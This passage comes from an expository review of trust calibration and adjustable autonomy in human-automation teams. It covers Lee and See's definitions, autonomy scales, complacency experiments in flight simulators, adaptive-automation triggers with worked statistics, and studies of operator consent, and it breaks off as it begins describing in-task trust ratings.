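# Trust Calibration in Human-Autonomy Teams: Operator Feedback and Adjustable AI Autonomy

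## Trust, reliance and levels of autonomy

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and a machine that can act on its own, working interdependently on a shared task. Examples include a pilot with an autopilot and a programmer with a coding agent, which is software that writes and runs code with little prompting. Here, "operator" means anyone who works with the machine, supervises it or approves its actions. Researchers who study these teams repeatedly ask how far the operator should rely on the machine and how much the machine should do before a person has to act.

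In a hypothetical case, a clerk at an insurance company handles claims with a program that reads each file and recommends paying or refusing. The program is usually right. The clerk can follow its recommendation or open the file and decide independently. The company wants the clerk to check the program when it is likely to be wrong and follow its recommendation otherwise.

To bring that about, the company needs a signal, a rule that turns the signal into a decision, and something to adjust. The signal could be the clerk's rating of the program after each claim, software's estimate of the clerk's trust based on how often the clerk opens files, or an auditor's measure of how many recommendations turn out right. If *T* is the clerk's trust and *R* the program's accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule could be to step in whenever *T* − *R* exceeds 0.15. The company could then adjust the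 information on the screen (such as a warning or a confidence figure), the program's behaviour (such as how cautiously it recommends), or its level of autonomy (such as whether it can pay small claims without asking). The clerk's reaction to the change alters the signal, and the process repeats.

Small choices in this loop matter a good deal. Suppose the company counts every accepted recommendation as correct. If a clerk stops checking the recommendations and accepts them all, the program will look more accurate. A rule that grants more autonomy for higher accuracy will then loosen control when the clerk is no longer catching errors.

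### Trust and what operators do with it

Most of this research takes its definitions from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. They define trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the machine will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, in which the operator accepts the machine's output, delegates to it or leaves it unchecked. Lee and See linked the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour when circumstances allow.

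Circumstances often keep operators from relying on a machine they trust. They may have no time to switch it on, or switching it on may take more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect the choice. An insurance clerk may think poorly of a program and still accept all its output late on a Friday because the queue is long. This is why Lee and See resisted a rival definition, more widely used in research on trust between people, which treats trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. If trust includes the willingness to act, its effect is hard to separate from that of circumstances such as a long queue.

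Trust also varies in its basis. Lee and See named three bases, which are performance (what the machine does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An operator who has only watched the machine succeed trusts it on performance alone, and one bad failure can undo that kind of trust. Operators who have not yet watched the machine work tend to start with high trust. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, described a common assumption that machines are perfect, which lasts until the first visible error and does not fully return. They revised Lee and See's model for machines that converse and negotiate with workers, since the original dealt with equipment that did not interact socially.

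Reliability is the probability that the machine performs a given task correctly under given conditions. Trust calibration is both the match between trust and reliability and the process of improving that match. Over-trust is more trust than the machine's reliability warrants, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on the people who work with it. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills,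 where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one case in a thousand is a fault, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal cases. In 1,000 cases, it will sound about once for a real fault and about ten times when there is none. Operators who learn to ignore the alarm are right that most of its alerts are false, but they will also miss the real fault.

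Two more terms, complacency and automation bias, describe misuse from the operator's side. Complacency means monitoring a machine less than its chance of failure warrants, usually after it has worked well. Most of the evidence for it comes from flight-simulator experiments. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information. It causes errors of commission, when the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when the operator misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The two concepts overlap, and researchers have proposed merging them.

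Neither is easy to infer from a person's attitudes. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the failures of an automated system with constant reliability, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. This is the opposite of what the scores would suggest. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

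### Scales of autonomy

The level of autonomy is how much of a task the machine may do before a person must act, approve or take over. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on controlling underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Later papers mostly reproduce a reworded version from 2000, paraphrased below.

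| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
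| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own program selects to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters more than any other. An inattentive operator stops the work at level 5, where nothing happens without approval, but not at level 6, where the system proceeds unless the operator objects.

A single level of automation describes a whole system poorly, however, because a machine may gather information entirely by itself and have no power to act on it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 that designers set a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, has fairly high automation for the first three functions and low automation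 for the last, so that a person controls the firing.

According to the model, designers can safely highly automate information gathering and analysis, but should automate decisions only moderately where lives are at risk, unless the machine is perfectly reliable. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) supports this with an experiment by Rovira and colleagues. Participants in a simulated battle had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and match a friendly unit against it. Some saw only relevant facts, such as the distances between units. Others got a ranked list of every pairing, the top three pairings, or the single best one. The aid was correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

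When the aid was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than facts did, and the single best choice improved it most. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply for everyone who had received recommendations, even the mildest kind, but not for those who had received only facts. The drop was larger with the 80% reliable aid than with the 60% reliable one. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's explanation is that operators are less likely to expect errors from an aid that rarely makes them, so they follow its errors more readily. They also note that a list of facts leaves the raw data in view, so the operator keeps weighing the options. The experiment is good evidence that oversight can get worse as an aid becomes more reliable. It is weaker evidence for a "moderate" setting, since even the ranked list of every option reduced accuracy when it was wrong.

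Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a newer scale for software agents built on language models in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to run without the user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They use "operator" only for the user at the lowest level. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent, tools and request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

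A user acting as operator plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it, perhaps keeping the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. With a consultant, the agent leads and asks which literature to explore further; the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. An approver sees the plan but is not asked for comments, and hears from the agent only when it needs something such as a password or approval of the final report's format. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

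The agent's ability is the same in all five versions. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before each step. This is useful for building a trust loop, because the system can lower the agent's autonomy without making it worse at its job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out an intended action. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

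Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on test tasks with no user, then adding approvals, then consultation, and so on until it reaches a set score. The least user involvement it needs to reach that score determines its level. But an agent may stall without a user because its designers built it to ask, or because it is not capable enough to continue, and the score alone would not distinguish these. The proposed measure therefore seems to mix autonomy with capability, which the definition kept separate.

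An agent's autonomy level also indicates less about its risk than the level's name suggests. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single simple approval to do so, and in practice the two carry similar risks. They leave open how designers can keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, nevertheless adopts the five levels and ties stricter governance to the higher ones.

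Operators do not always know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do with it.

### Who changes the level

In many systems, the level of autonomy is fixed at the design stage. When it can change during use, researchers distinguish adaptable autonomy, in which the operator changes the level, from adaptive autonomy, in which the system does. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable autonomy, since the pilot can adjust it at any time.

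Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list the signals that can trigger an adaptive system. Some systems respond to mission events, such as a threat appearing. Others use a model of the operator to predict overload, or measure the operator's performance or physiology during the task. Hybrids combine several of these methods. All are meant to avoid the over-reliance, fading skills and poor grasp of the situation that fixed automation tends to produce over time.

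An operator who sets the level of autonomy keeps authority and knows what the machine is doing, but has to attend to the setting, often when they have the least attention to spare. An operator who trusts the machine too much will also set the level too high. A system that sets the level itself can catch that mistake and saves the operator the work. Critics of this arrangement, including Billings and Woods (1994), objected that a machine that changes its own role becomes less predictable, which gives the operator one more thing to monitor.

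### Why matching averages is not enough

Trust and reliability can be numerically equal without calibration having succeeded. If the insurance clerk's program is right in 80 of 100 claims, and the clerk knows this and accepts 80 recommendations, then belief, acceptance and reliability are all at 80%.

If the clerk picks the 80 at random, about 64 of the accepted recommendations will be right and 16 wrong, and about 16 of the 20 rejected ones will have been right. The clerk will have misjudged about 32 claims out of 100, compared with 20 for a clerk who accepted everything.

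Random matching is a mixture of accepting everything and rejecting everything, so it can never beat both, even if accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one. Suppose a wrong acceptance does *c* times as much harm as a wrong rejection. The total harm is then 20*c* for accepting everything, 80 for rejecting everything, and 16*c* + 16 for random matching. Accepting everything does the least harm when *c* is below 4, and rejecting everything does the least when *c* is above 4. At exactly 4, all three do equal harm.

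The clerk needs a way to tell good recommendations from bad ones, case by case. Suppose the program gets 72 of 75 routine claims right but only 8 of 25 unusual ones, so it is still right 80 times out of 100. A clerk who accepts every routine recommendation and rejects every unusual one accepts 3 wrong answers and rejects 8 right ones. That makes 11 misjudgements, compared with 32 for the clerk who chooses at random. Yet this clerk accepts only 75 recommendations, so comparing the acceptance rate with the program's accuracy would make this clerk look slightly less well calibrated than the one choosing at random.

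Lee and See described this difference using two terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust varies with the machine's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. The second clerk's trust has high functional specificity because it is high for routine claims and low for unusual ones.

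Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise, offers a number for this ability. The sensitivity measure d′ (read "d-prime") compares how often the operator accepts right answers with how often the operator accepts wrong ones:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of right answers that the operator accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong answers accepted. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is about −0.84. For the random clerk, both shares are 0.8, so d′ is zero. For the clerk who sorts by type of claim, *H* is 72 out of 80 and *F* is 3 out of 20, so d′ is 1.28 + 1.04, or about 2.3.

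| Clerk | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 0 |
| Sorts by type of claim | 72 | 3 | 75 | 2.3 |
| Equally discerning, more cautious | 60 | 1 | 61 | 2.3 |

The cautious clerk in the last row shows why d′ is useful. This clerk tells right from wrong as well as the one who sorts by type, but demands more evidence before accepting. Signal detection theory treats that demand as a separate quantity, the criterion. The company should prefer the cautious clerk only if a wrong acceptance costs more than six times as much as a wrong rejection. Telling an operator to trust the machine more or less will mostly move the criterion. To raise d′, the operator needs information that bears on the case at hand, such as a view of the raw data, a confidence figure that falls when the machine is wrong,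 or knowledge of which tasks the machine handles badly.

In this simple form, the measure assumes that the evidence for right and for wrong answers follows two normal curves of equal width. The analyst also has to apply a correction when an operator accepts all the right answers or none of the wrong ones, because *z* then becomes infinite. The more serious problem is that estimating *F* requires enough wrong answers. If a machine errs once in a hundred cases, a day's work gives almost no information about *F*, yet operators stop checking machines that reliable.

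### Measuring trust by measuring reliance

Researchers compute d′ from what the operator accepted and whether it was right, without considering what the operator felt. Much of the literature still reports such results as findings about trust. Benk and Sokol (2026) object to this in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. Studies have linked the number of times a user follows the AI to both concepts. In a typical experiment, researchers make the AI more or less trustworthy, count how often people follow it, and draw a conclusion about trust from that count.

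Beyond measurement, Benk and Sokol object that calibration presupposes that someone can identify the correct answer, that the standard of correctness does not change, and that the operator has already settled on goals and options. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. A decision aid recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the aid was well placed, but the question that mattered was whether to take the shortest path at all. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, but they think the field has extended it to ill-defined ones without checking whether it still applies.

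One reply is that calibration only needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that Benk and Sokol discuss, use statistical decision theory to measure reliance. They assume known payoffs, an operator who updates beliefs rationally and a best possible score to compare against. Benk and Sokol answer that these assumptions hold only when the problem is already well defined. That seems right, but many tasks still meet that condition. An insurance claim has an answer that an auditor can establish later, and so does the question of whether a navigation system has lost the ship's position. Software work is more mixed, because part of it has testable answers and part consists of finding out what the customer wants.

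Within that scope, there are good reasons to keep measuring reliance. Harm comes from what people do. The company pays a bad claim because the clerk accepted it, whatever the clerk thought of the program. Software can also record acceptances without interrupting the work. And people's reports of their own calibration can't replace an outside check. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom judged a system they chose themselves. People who trusted their system more were also more likely to say that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and those who said so reported relying on it more (0.60). The survey did not measure how well any of the systems performed, as Rehman states, so over-trusting users who felt well calibrated would also fit this pattern.

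Reliance alone is an incomplete measure of trust, which matters when a system uses it to make adjustments. Two clerks might each accept 80% of the recommendations of a program that is right 80% of the time. One over-trusts the program, believing it is right 95% of the time, and rejects a fifth of its recommendations only because a supervisor insists on it. The other under-trusts it, believing it is right 60% of the time, but accepts more than that because the queue is long. Once the supervisor relaxes or the queue clears, the first clerk will accept more recommendations and the second will accept fewer. Until then, a rule based only on acceptance rates would treat them the same.

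## Flight-simulator experiments in returning tasks to the operator

Operators can also come to rely too much on a machine that has not changed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced this effect with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part, in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

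Researchers still use simulations of this kind. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) used one with US Army aviators. The operator has four simple tasks that compete for their eyes and hands. They hold a drifting circle over a square with a joystick and switch pumps to keep two draining fuel tanks near a target level. They also have five seconds to press the right button when a warning light comes on, and have to retune the radio when a message names their callsign.

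The 1993 experiments varied the share of malfunctions that the routine caught. For some participants the share stayed high or low throughout, while for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those with the alternating one. In the complacency questionnaire study that the same three researchers published that year, even the better group missed nearly half of a constant system's failures.

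Changes in the routine's performance seem to have kept people checking. Trust in its average performance doesn't explain the result well, because if people had checked as often as the routine's record warranted, a steadily poor routine should have kept them at least as alert as one that was poor half the time.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency is therefore usually attributed to where operators look, not to an inability to spot failures. If faults show on a gauge for 10 seconds each, an operator who glances at it every 10 seconds will catch them all, while one who glances every 30 seconds will catch about a third. After 20 uneventful minutes, moving some of those glances to the tracking task improves the tracking and does no visible harm.

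If a missed fault does little harm and poor tracking does a lot, an operator may do best to check for faults only every 30 seconds. A low detection rate therefore shows that operators miss failures, but concluding that they monitor too little also requires weighing the harm from missed faults against the harm from poor tracking.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, had described the wider problem in a 1983 paper called *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person. That person gets no practice at the work while doing the tiring job of watching a machine that rarely needs help. When the machine fails, the person has to do the hardest part of the job with skills that have declined. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, though their employers might expect them to need less.

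### Ten minutes of manual control

One possible remedy is to return the task to the operator occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this over three 30-minute sessions. Participants again did the tracking and fuel tasks while automation handled the engine readings. In the "model-based" group, everyone took over the engine task on a fixed schedule, for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen short of a set criterion took it over. In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

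All the groups detected few failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten manual minutes, both groups that had received the task back detected significantly more failures in the later automated blocks than they had before. The benefit lasted for at least part of the roughly 40 minutes that remained. A 90-minute experiment can't show how soon it would have worn off or how often an airline would have to repeat the treatment.

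The scheduled group's results are more informative than the performance-based group's. People selected for a bad score tend to do better next time regardless, because some of them were only unlucky. But everyone in the scheduled group took the task back, so selection can't explain that group's improvement. The performance rule has a practical advantage, since operators who are already monitoring well don't have to take the task back. However, detection was so low in every group that the rule may not have exempted many operators.

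The reason ten minutes of manual work helped is less clear. The participants may have relearned what an engine fault looks like, or the interruption may have broken a habit of ignoring the gauge. Either explanation fits the result, but they have different implications for system design. Relearning would require the operator to do the actual task, whereas a brief alert might interrupt the habit just as well and require much less work from the operator.

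### Signals that could trigger a change

Returning tasks to the operator on a schedule ignores how the operator is doing. Most adaptive automation designs use a signal instead, though every signal omits some information.

Critical events, such as an engine fire or the start of a landing, are the simplest triggers because a designer can list them in advance and operators can learn the list. But an event trigger works the same way whether the pilot is rested or exhausted, and it does nothing in an unlisted situation. It also would not have helped participants in the 1990s experiments, whose monitoring declined during a long, uneventful stretch.

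The operator's performance is closer to what the designer cares about, but the system can respond only after the operator has made mistakes. Poor performance is also ambiguous. An operator who misses a warning light may be bored, in which case more work could help, or overloaded, in which case more work would make things worse. Parasuraman and colleagues responded to poor monitoring by giving the operator a task, whereas many later systems respond to poor performance by taking one away.

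That difference may explain why performance triggers have a mixed reputation. Johnson's (2025) meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive automation, *Teaming With Technology*, cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with event triggers or switching by the operator. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about the system taking over when they falter. That worry wouldn't apply to a system that gives them more to do.

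Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity have the advantage of not requiring the operator to do anything. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used participants' brain signals to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. But Vogl and colleagues describe such real-time signals as noisy and say they vary with the person and the context. They also note that a model that works for one operator often works poorly for another. Pupil size, for instance, increases with mental effort but also responds to light, so Vogl and colleagues had to take separate resting measurements for their two screen layouts, which differed in brightness.

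Vogl and colleagues used a workload model instead of live measurements. They calculated in advance how much the tasks in their simulation would interfere with one another in each of the 192 combinations of task states, and the software looked up the current combination as it ran. It could show the estimated workload over the previous ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. The projection was possible because the software had the script for the whole session, which no real cockpit has. A model like this also gives the same estimate regardless of the operator's experience or fatigue.

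Some designers combine signals, for example by having the system act only when performance drops and estimated workload is high. This helps distinguish overloaded operators from bored ones, but it also means the system does nothing if it misses either signal.

Johnson found that adaptive systems moderately improved task performance compared with fixed automation or manual work (standardised difference about 0.35, confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60). Triggers based on the operator's state gave the strongest benefits, followed by event triggers, while performance triggers gave the smallest and least consistent benefits. This ranking is less certain than the overall result because there are no separate effect sizes for each kind of trigger, and the studies also differed in their tasks and fields.

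### Acting on a noisy score

Even when a signal measures the right thing, it varies by chance. Suppose a system requires operators to catch 80% of faults, tests them on ten faults at a time, and returns the task to manual control if they catch fewer than eight. An operator who truly catches 80% of faults would still score below eight on about a third of the tests.

If the ten trials are independent, the chance of exactly *k* correct answers is

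P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of ten. Adding this up for every score from 0 to 7 gives 0.32. The rule will therefore act in about a third of all blocks on an operator who meets the standard exactly. Over ten blocks, it is almost certain (98%) to do so at least once. If the system acts only below 6, the chance falls to about 3% per block.

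The lower threshold has a cost, which appears when the operator really does get worse. Suppose the operator's true accuracy falls to 60%.

| Rule | Acts on an operator at 80% | Acts on an operator at 60% | Average trials before it acts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 of 10 | 32% of blocks | 83% of blocks | 12 |
| Below 6 of 10 | 3% of blocks | 37% of blocks | 27 |

Requiring two signals to agree has a similar effect. If two independent signals each have the first rule's error rates, both will fire by chance in only 10% of blocks, but both will catch the real decline in only 69%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since signals from the same tired person tend to be wrong at the same time.

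A system that changes the machine's autonomy at a threshold also needs a rule for changing it back. If it lowers autonomy after any score below 8 and restores it after any score of 8 or more, autonomy will change about 44 times in 100 blocks for the operator who is steadily at 80%, even though the operator's underlying performance stays the same. If the system instead lowers autonomy below 6 and restores it only at 9 or 10, it will change about 6 times. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats also use it to avoid frequent switching. The simulation by Vogl and colleagues has such a gap. The system offers to take a task when estimated workload reaches an upper threshold and to give one back when it reaches a lower one. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes a similar aim of keeping the operator's workload within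 a suitable band, so that automation also scales down when there is less to do.

The drawback of the gap is slower recovery after a false alarm. An operator with 80% accuracy has a 38% chance of scoring 9 or 10 in each block, so getting the automation back takes about 27 trials on average.

A designer can also set a minimum dwell time, such as three blocks, before the system may change a setting again, which gives the operator time to settle. Vogl and colleagues point out that workload can jump when control moves without warning and the operator has to catch up, so rapid changes could cause the overload that the system is supposed to prevent. But if the operator's performance collapses just after a change, the system will not respond for 30 trials. Designers usually want an exception for emergencies, which adds an event trigger to the performance trigger. A wrong change also does less harm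 if it moves only part of the task, an option that Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared with reallocating all of it.

More trials would reduce both kinds of error. With 50 trials and a rule that acts below 35 correct, the system would act on the 80% operator about 3% of the time and on the 60% operator about 90% of the time. But when the operator's job is to catch the machine's failures, each failure is one trial, so trials accumulate slowly. If a fault occurs every minute and the machine misses one in eight, ten trials take 80 minutes and 50 take nearly seven hours. Trials would accumulate even more slowly with a more reliable machine, so performance triggers are slowest when complacency is most likely.

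### When highly automated systems fail

Fixing automation at a modest level might be a simpler way to keep the operator involved. The main evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of this approach comes from a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch, which covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or also took on a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the information.

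The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely the ranks tracked the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better performance in routine conditions (0.51), but with worse performance when the automation failed and the operator had to take over (−0.34), and with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). They called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. The battle simulation by Rovira and colleagues fits this finding, since wrong recommendations did more harm than incomplete facts, but it was one of the 18 experiments and so isn't independent support.

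Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the lumberjack effect holds in real workplaces. In a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, expert operators doing licensed-level work ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, guided by a computer with varying degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than those with less, and they scored better on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

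Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a plant valve failed while the computer that guided the crews kept working, and a working aid could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings showed a trend in the direction that the lumberjack model predicts.

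The objection about the valve seems to rule out the nuclear study as a test of that prediction, but it doesn't make the laboratory evidence any more general. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 18 experiments lacked real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning also make an argument that better experiments would not answer. They think complex plants differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can deduce how people will perform in them from averages over simpler tasks. If they are right, a designer would have to study each plant separately.

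The trade-off is a reason to vary the level of adaptive automation over time. A system can run at a high level for most of a shift, when routine performance matters most, and drop to a lower level often enough to keep the operator able to take over. Johnson found a modest benefit for safety and failure handling (about 0.30). Bainbridge's concern about fading skills has received much less attention. None of the 35 studies measured skills over the long term, and only two tested whether people could still do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other a slight decline after adaptive automation.

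### Who should make the switch

Vogl and colleagues tested whether the system should need the operator's consent to hand over or take back a task. Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, each flew four ten-minute blocks. In two blocks, the system only made suggestions. When estimated workload crossed the upper threshold, the switch for one task turned red, and the pilot could hand that task over or ignore the suggestion. A green switch suggested taking a task back. In the other two blocks, the system made the changes itself, and the pilot could not refuse or start one. The researchers also varied whether a panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds. The automation performed each task at about 80%, or 85% for tracking, so handing everything over was not always wise.

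The simulation froze from time to time so that pilots could answer questions about the situation. Pilots understood the situation better when they had made the changes themselves. Without the panel, they scored 0.85 out of 1 on comprehension, compared with 0.70 when the system had made the changes. With the panel, the scores were 0.82 and 0.57. This was the largest effect of consent in the experiment, but it is partly to be expected, because one question was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and people are more likely to remember a switch they flipped themselves. On questions about immediate facts, such as which warning lights were on, pilots scored somewhat lower with voluntary switching.

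Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary switching improved trust calibration, although their trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. They rely mainly on eye tracking, which showed that pilots spent less time looking at automated tasks when they had chosen to automate them, most clearly for the fuel task. The researchers interpret this as trust. But the automation was wrong roughly one time in five, so looking at it less could also be the start of complacency. To tell the two apart, they would have needed to count how many of the automation's errors the pilots caught, as the experiments of the 1990s did.

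Their advice to hide the panel during demanding flying has weaker support. They report that the panel raised workload and made pilots worse at anticipating what would happen next. Yet average anticipation scores were higher with the panel (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36), and average multitasking efficiency was also better with the panel. Pilots rated their workload nearly the same in all four conditions.

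The comparison also leaves out a common arrangement, in which the system acts first and the operator can reverse the action. Johnson recommends this kind of rapid override. It avoids the main problem with asking first, which is that every suggestion gives a busy person another decision to make, and people who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them. The argument for letting the system act alone is stronger when the operator can't respond, as when a pilot has passed out. Casner and Schooler, whose view Vogl and colleagues discuss, regard forced changes as a safety net for an operator who is incapacitated or slow to react.

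Letting operators choose the level of automation seems to benefit how they work more than the results they get. Johnson reports that Sauer and colleagues found that, under high stress, operators who controlled the level themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident than those whose system controlled it. Under low stress, neither arrangement clearly improved performance on the main task. Operators who have stopped watching the machine are also less likely to notice when they should take a task back. Some driver-assistance systems therefore withdraw automation from inattentive drivers without giving them a choice.

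In a third arrangement, people agree on the rules beforehand and the system applies them. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams working with robots in dangerous places write a concept of operations for variable autonomy before they deploy. A concept of operations, a term from military planning, describes how a team will use a system in practice. Theirs would set out which tasks the robot may do alone, which need supervision and which a person must control remotely. It would give the conditions for moving between these levels, with numerical thresholds if the system makes the change itself. It would also specify what the robot must report, when it must signal uncertainty, and who is responsible for its actions.

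In their examples, a slow rover mapping an empty building might have full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians would have to drop to a lower level, either when a person steps in or when the drone hands back control. A robot choosing between watching a target building and helping a civilian leave should pass the decision to a person. The level of autonomy thus depends on the stakes as well as the robot's past performance, and a rule based only on scores would leave out the stakes.

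Agreeing the rules in advance answers much of the old objection that a machine that changes its own role is unpredictable, because the team knows what will trigger a change and can rehearse it. The team also has time to calculate and debate thresholds, including how many unnecessary changes to accept in exchange for a faster response when a change is needed. But the triggering condition still has to be detected. A threshold on battery charge or location is easy to check, whereas a robot that must hand over control in a morally difficult situation first has to recognise that it is in one.

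Webb and Hunt predict that the framework will raise trust before a mission by clarifying roles and reducing uncertainty. This is plausible, but they have not tested the framework as a whole. It suits teams that have time to prepare. Firefighters who meet an unfamiliar robot at an emergency can't negotiate thresholds for it, so for such cases Webb and Hunt suggest standard rules across each field, such as the emergency services, that people could learn before they see the robot.

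## Rescue-robot operators and fighter pilots who rated their trust during the task

An operator's errors and heart rate can suggest fatigue or overload, but it is hard to tell from them what the operator thinks of the machine, so researchers usually ask in a questionnaire. Lewis, Sycara and Walker point out in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that people can't conveniently fill one in while they work, so they do it afterwards. A single score at the end is adequate if the machine makes errors at a steady rate. But if a robot works well, fails for a few minutes and then recovers, the score can't show when the operator stopped trusting it or for how long.

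Two research groups instead repeatedly asked participants one short question during the task. One group, which included Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco, studied people driving a ground robot. The other, at the simulator company CAE, first studied people directing rescue drones and later studied pilots in a fighter cockpit.

### Driving a robot that sometimes turned the wrong way

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, had people drive a real robot through a slalom course of boxes. Labels on the boxes gave directions such as "turn right", which the operator could read through the robot's camera. The robot followed a route that the experimenters had set in advance, so they could decide where it would go wrong. It seemed to read the same directions from printed codes, so its errors looked like misread codes.

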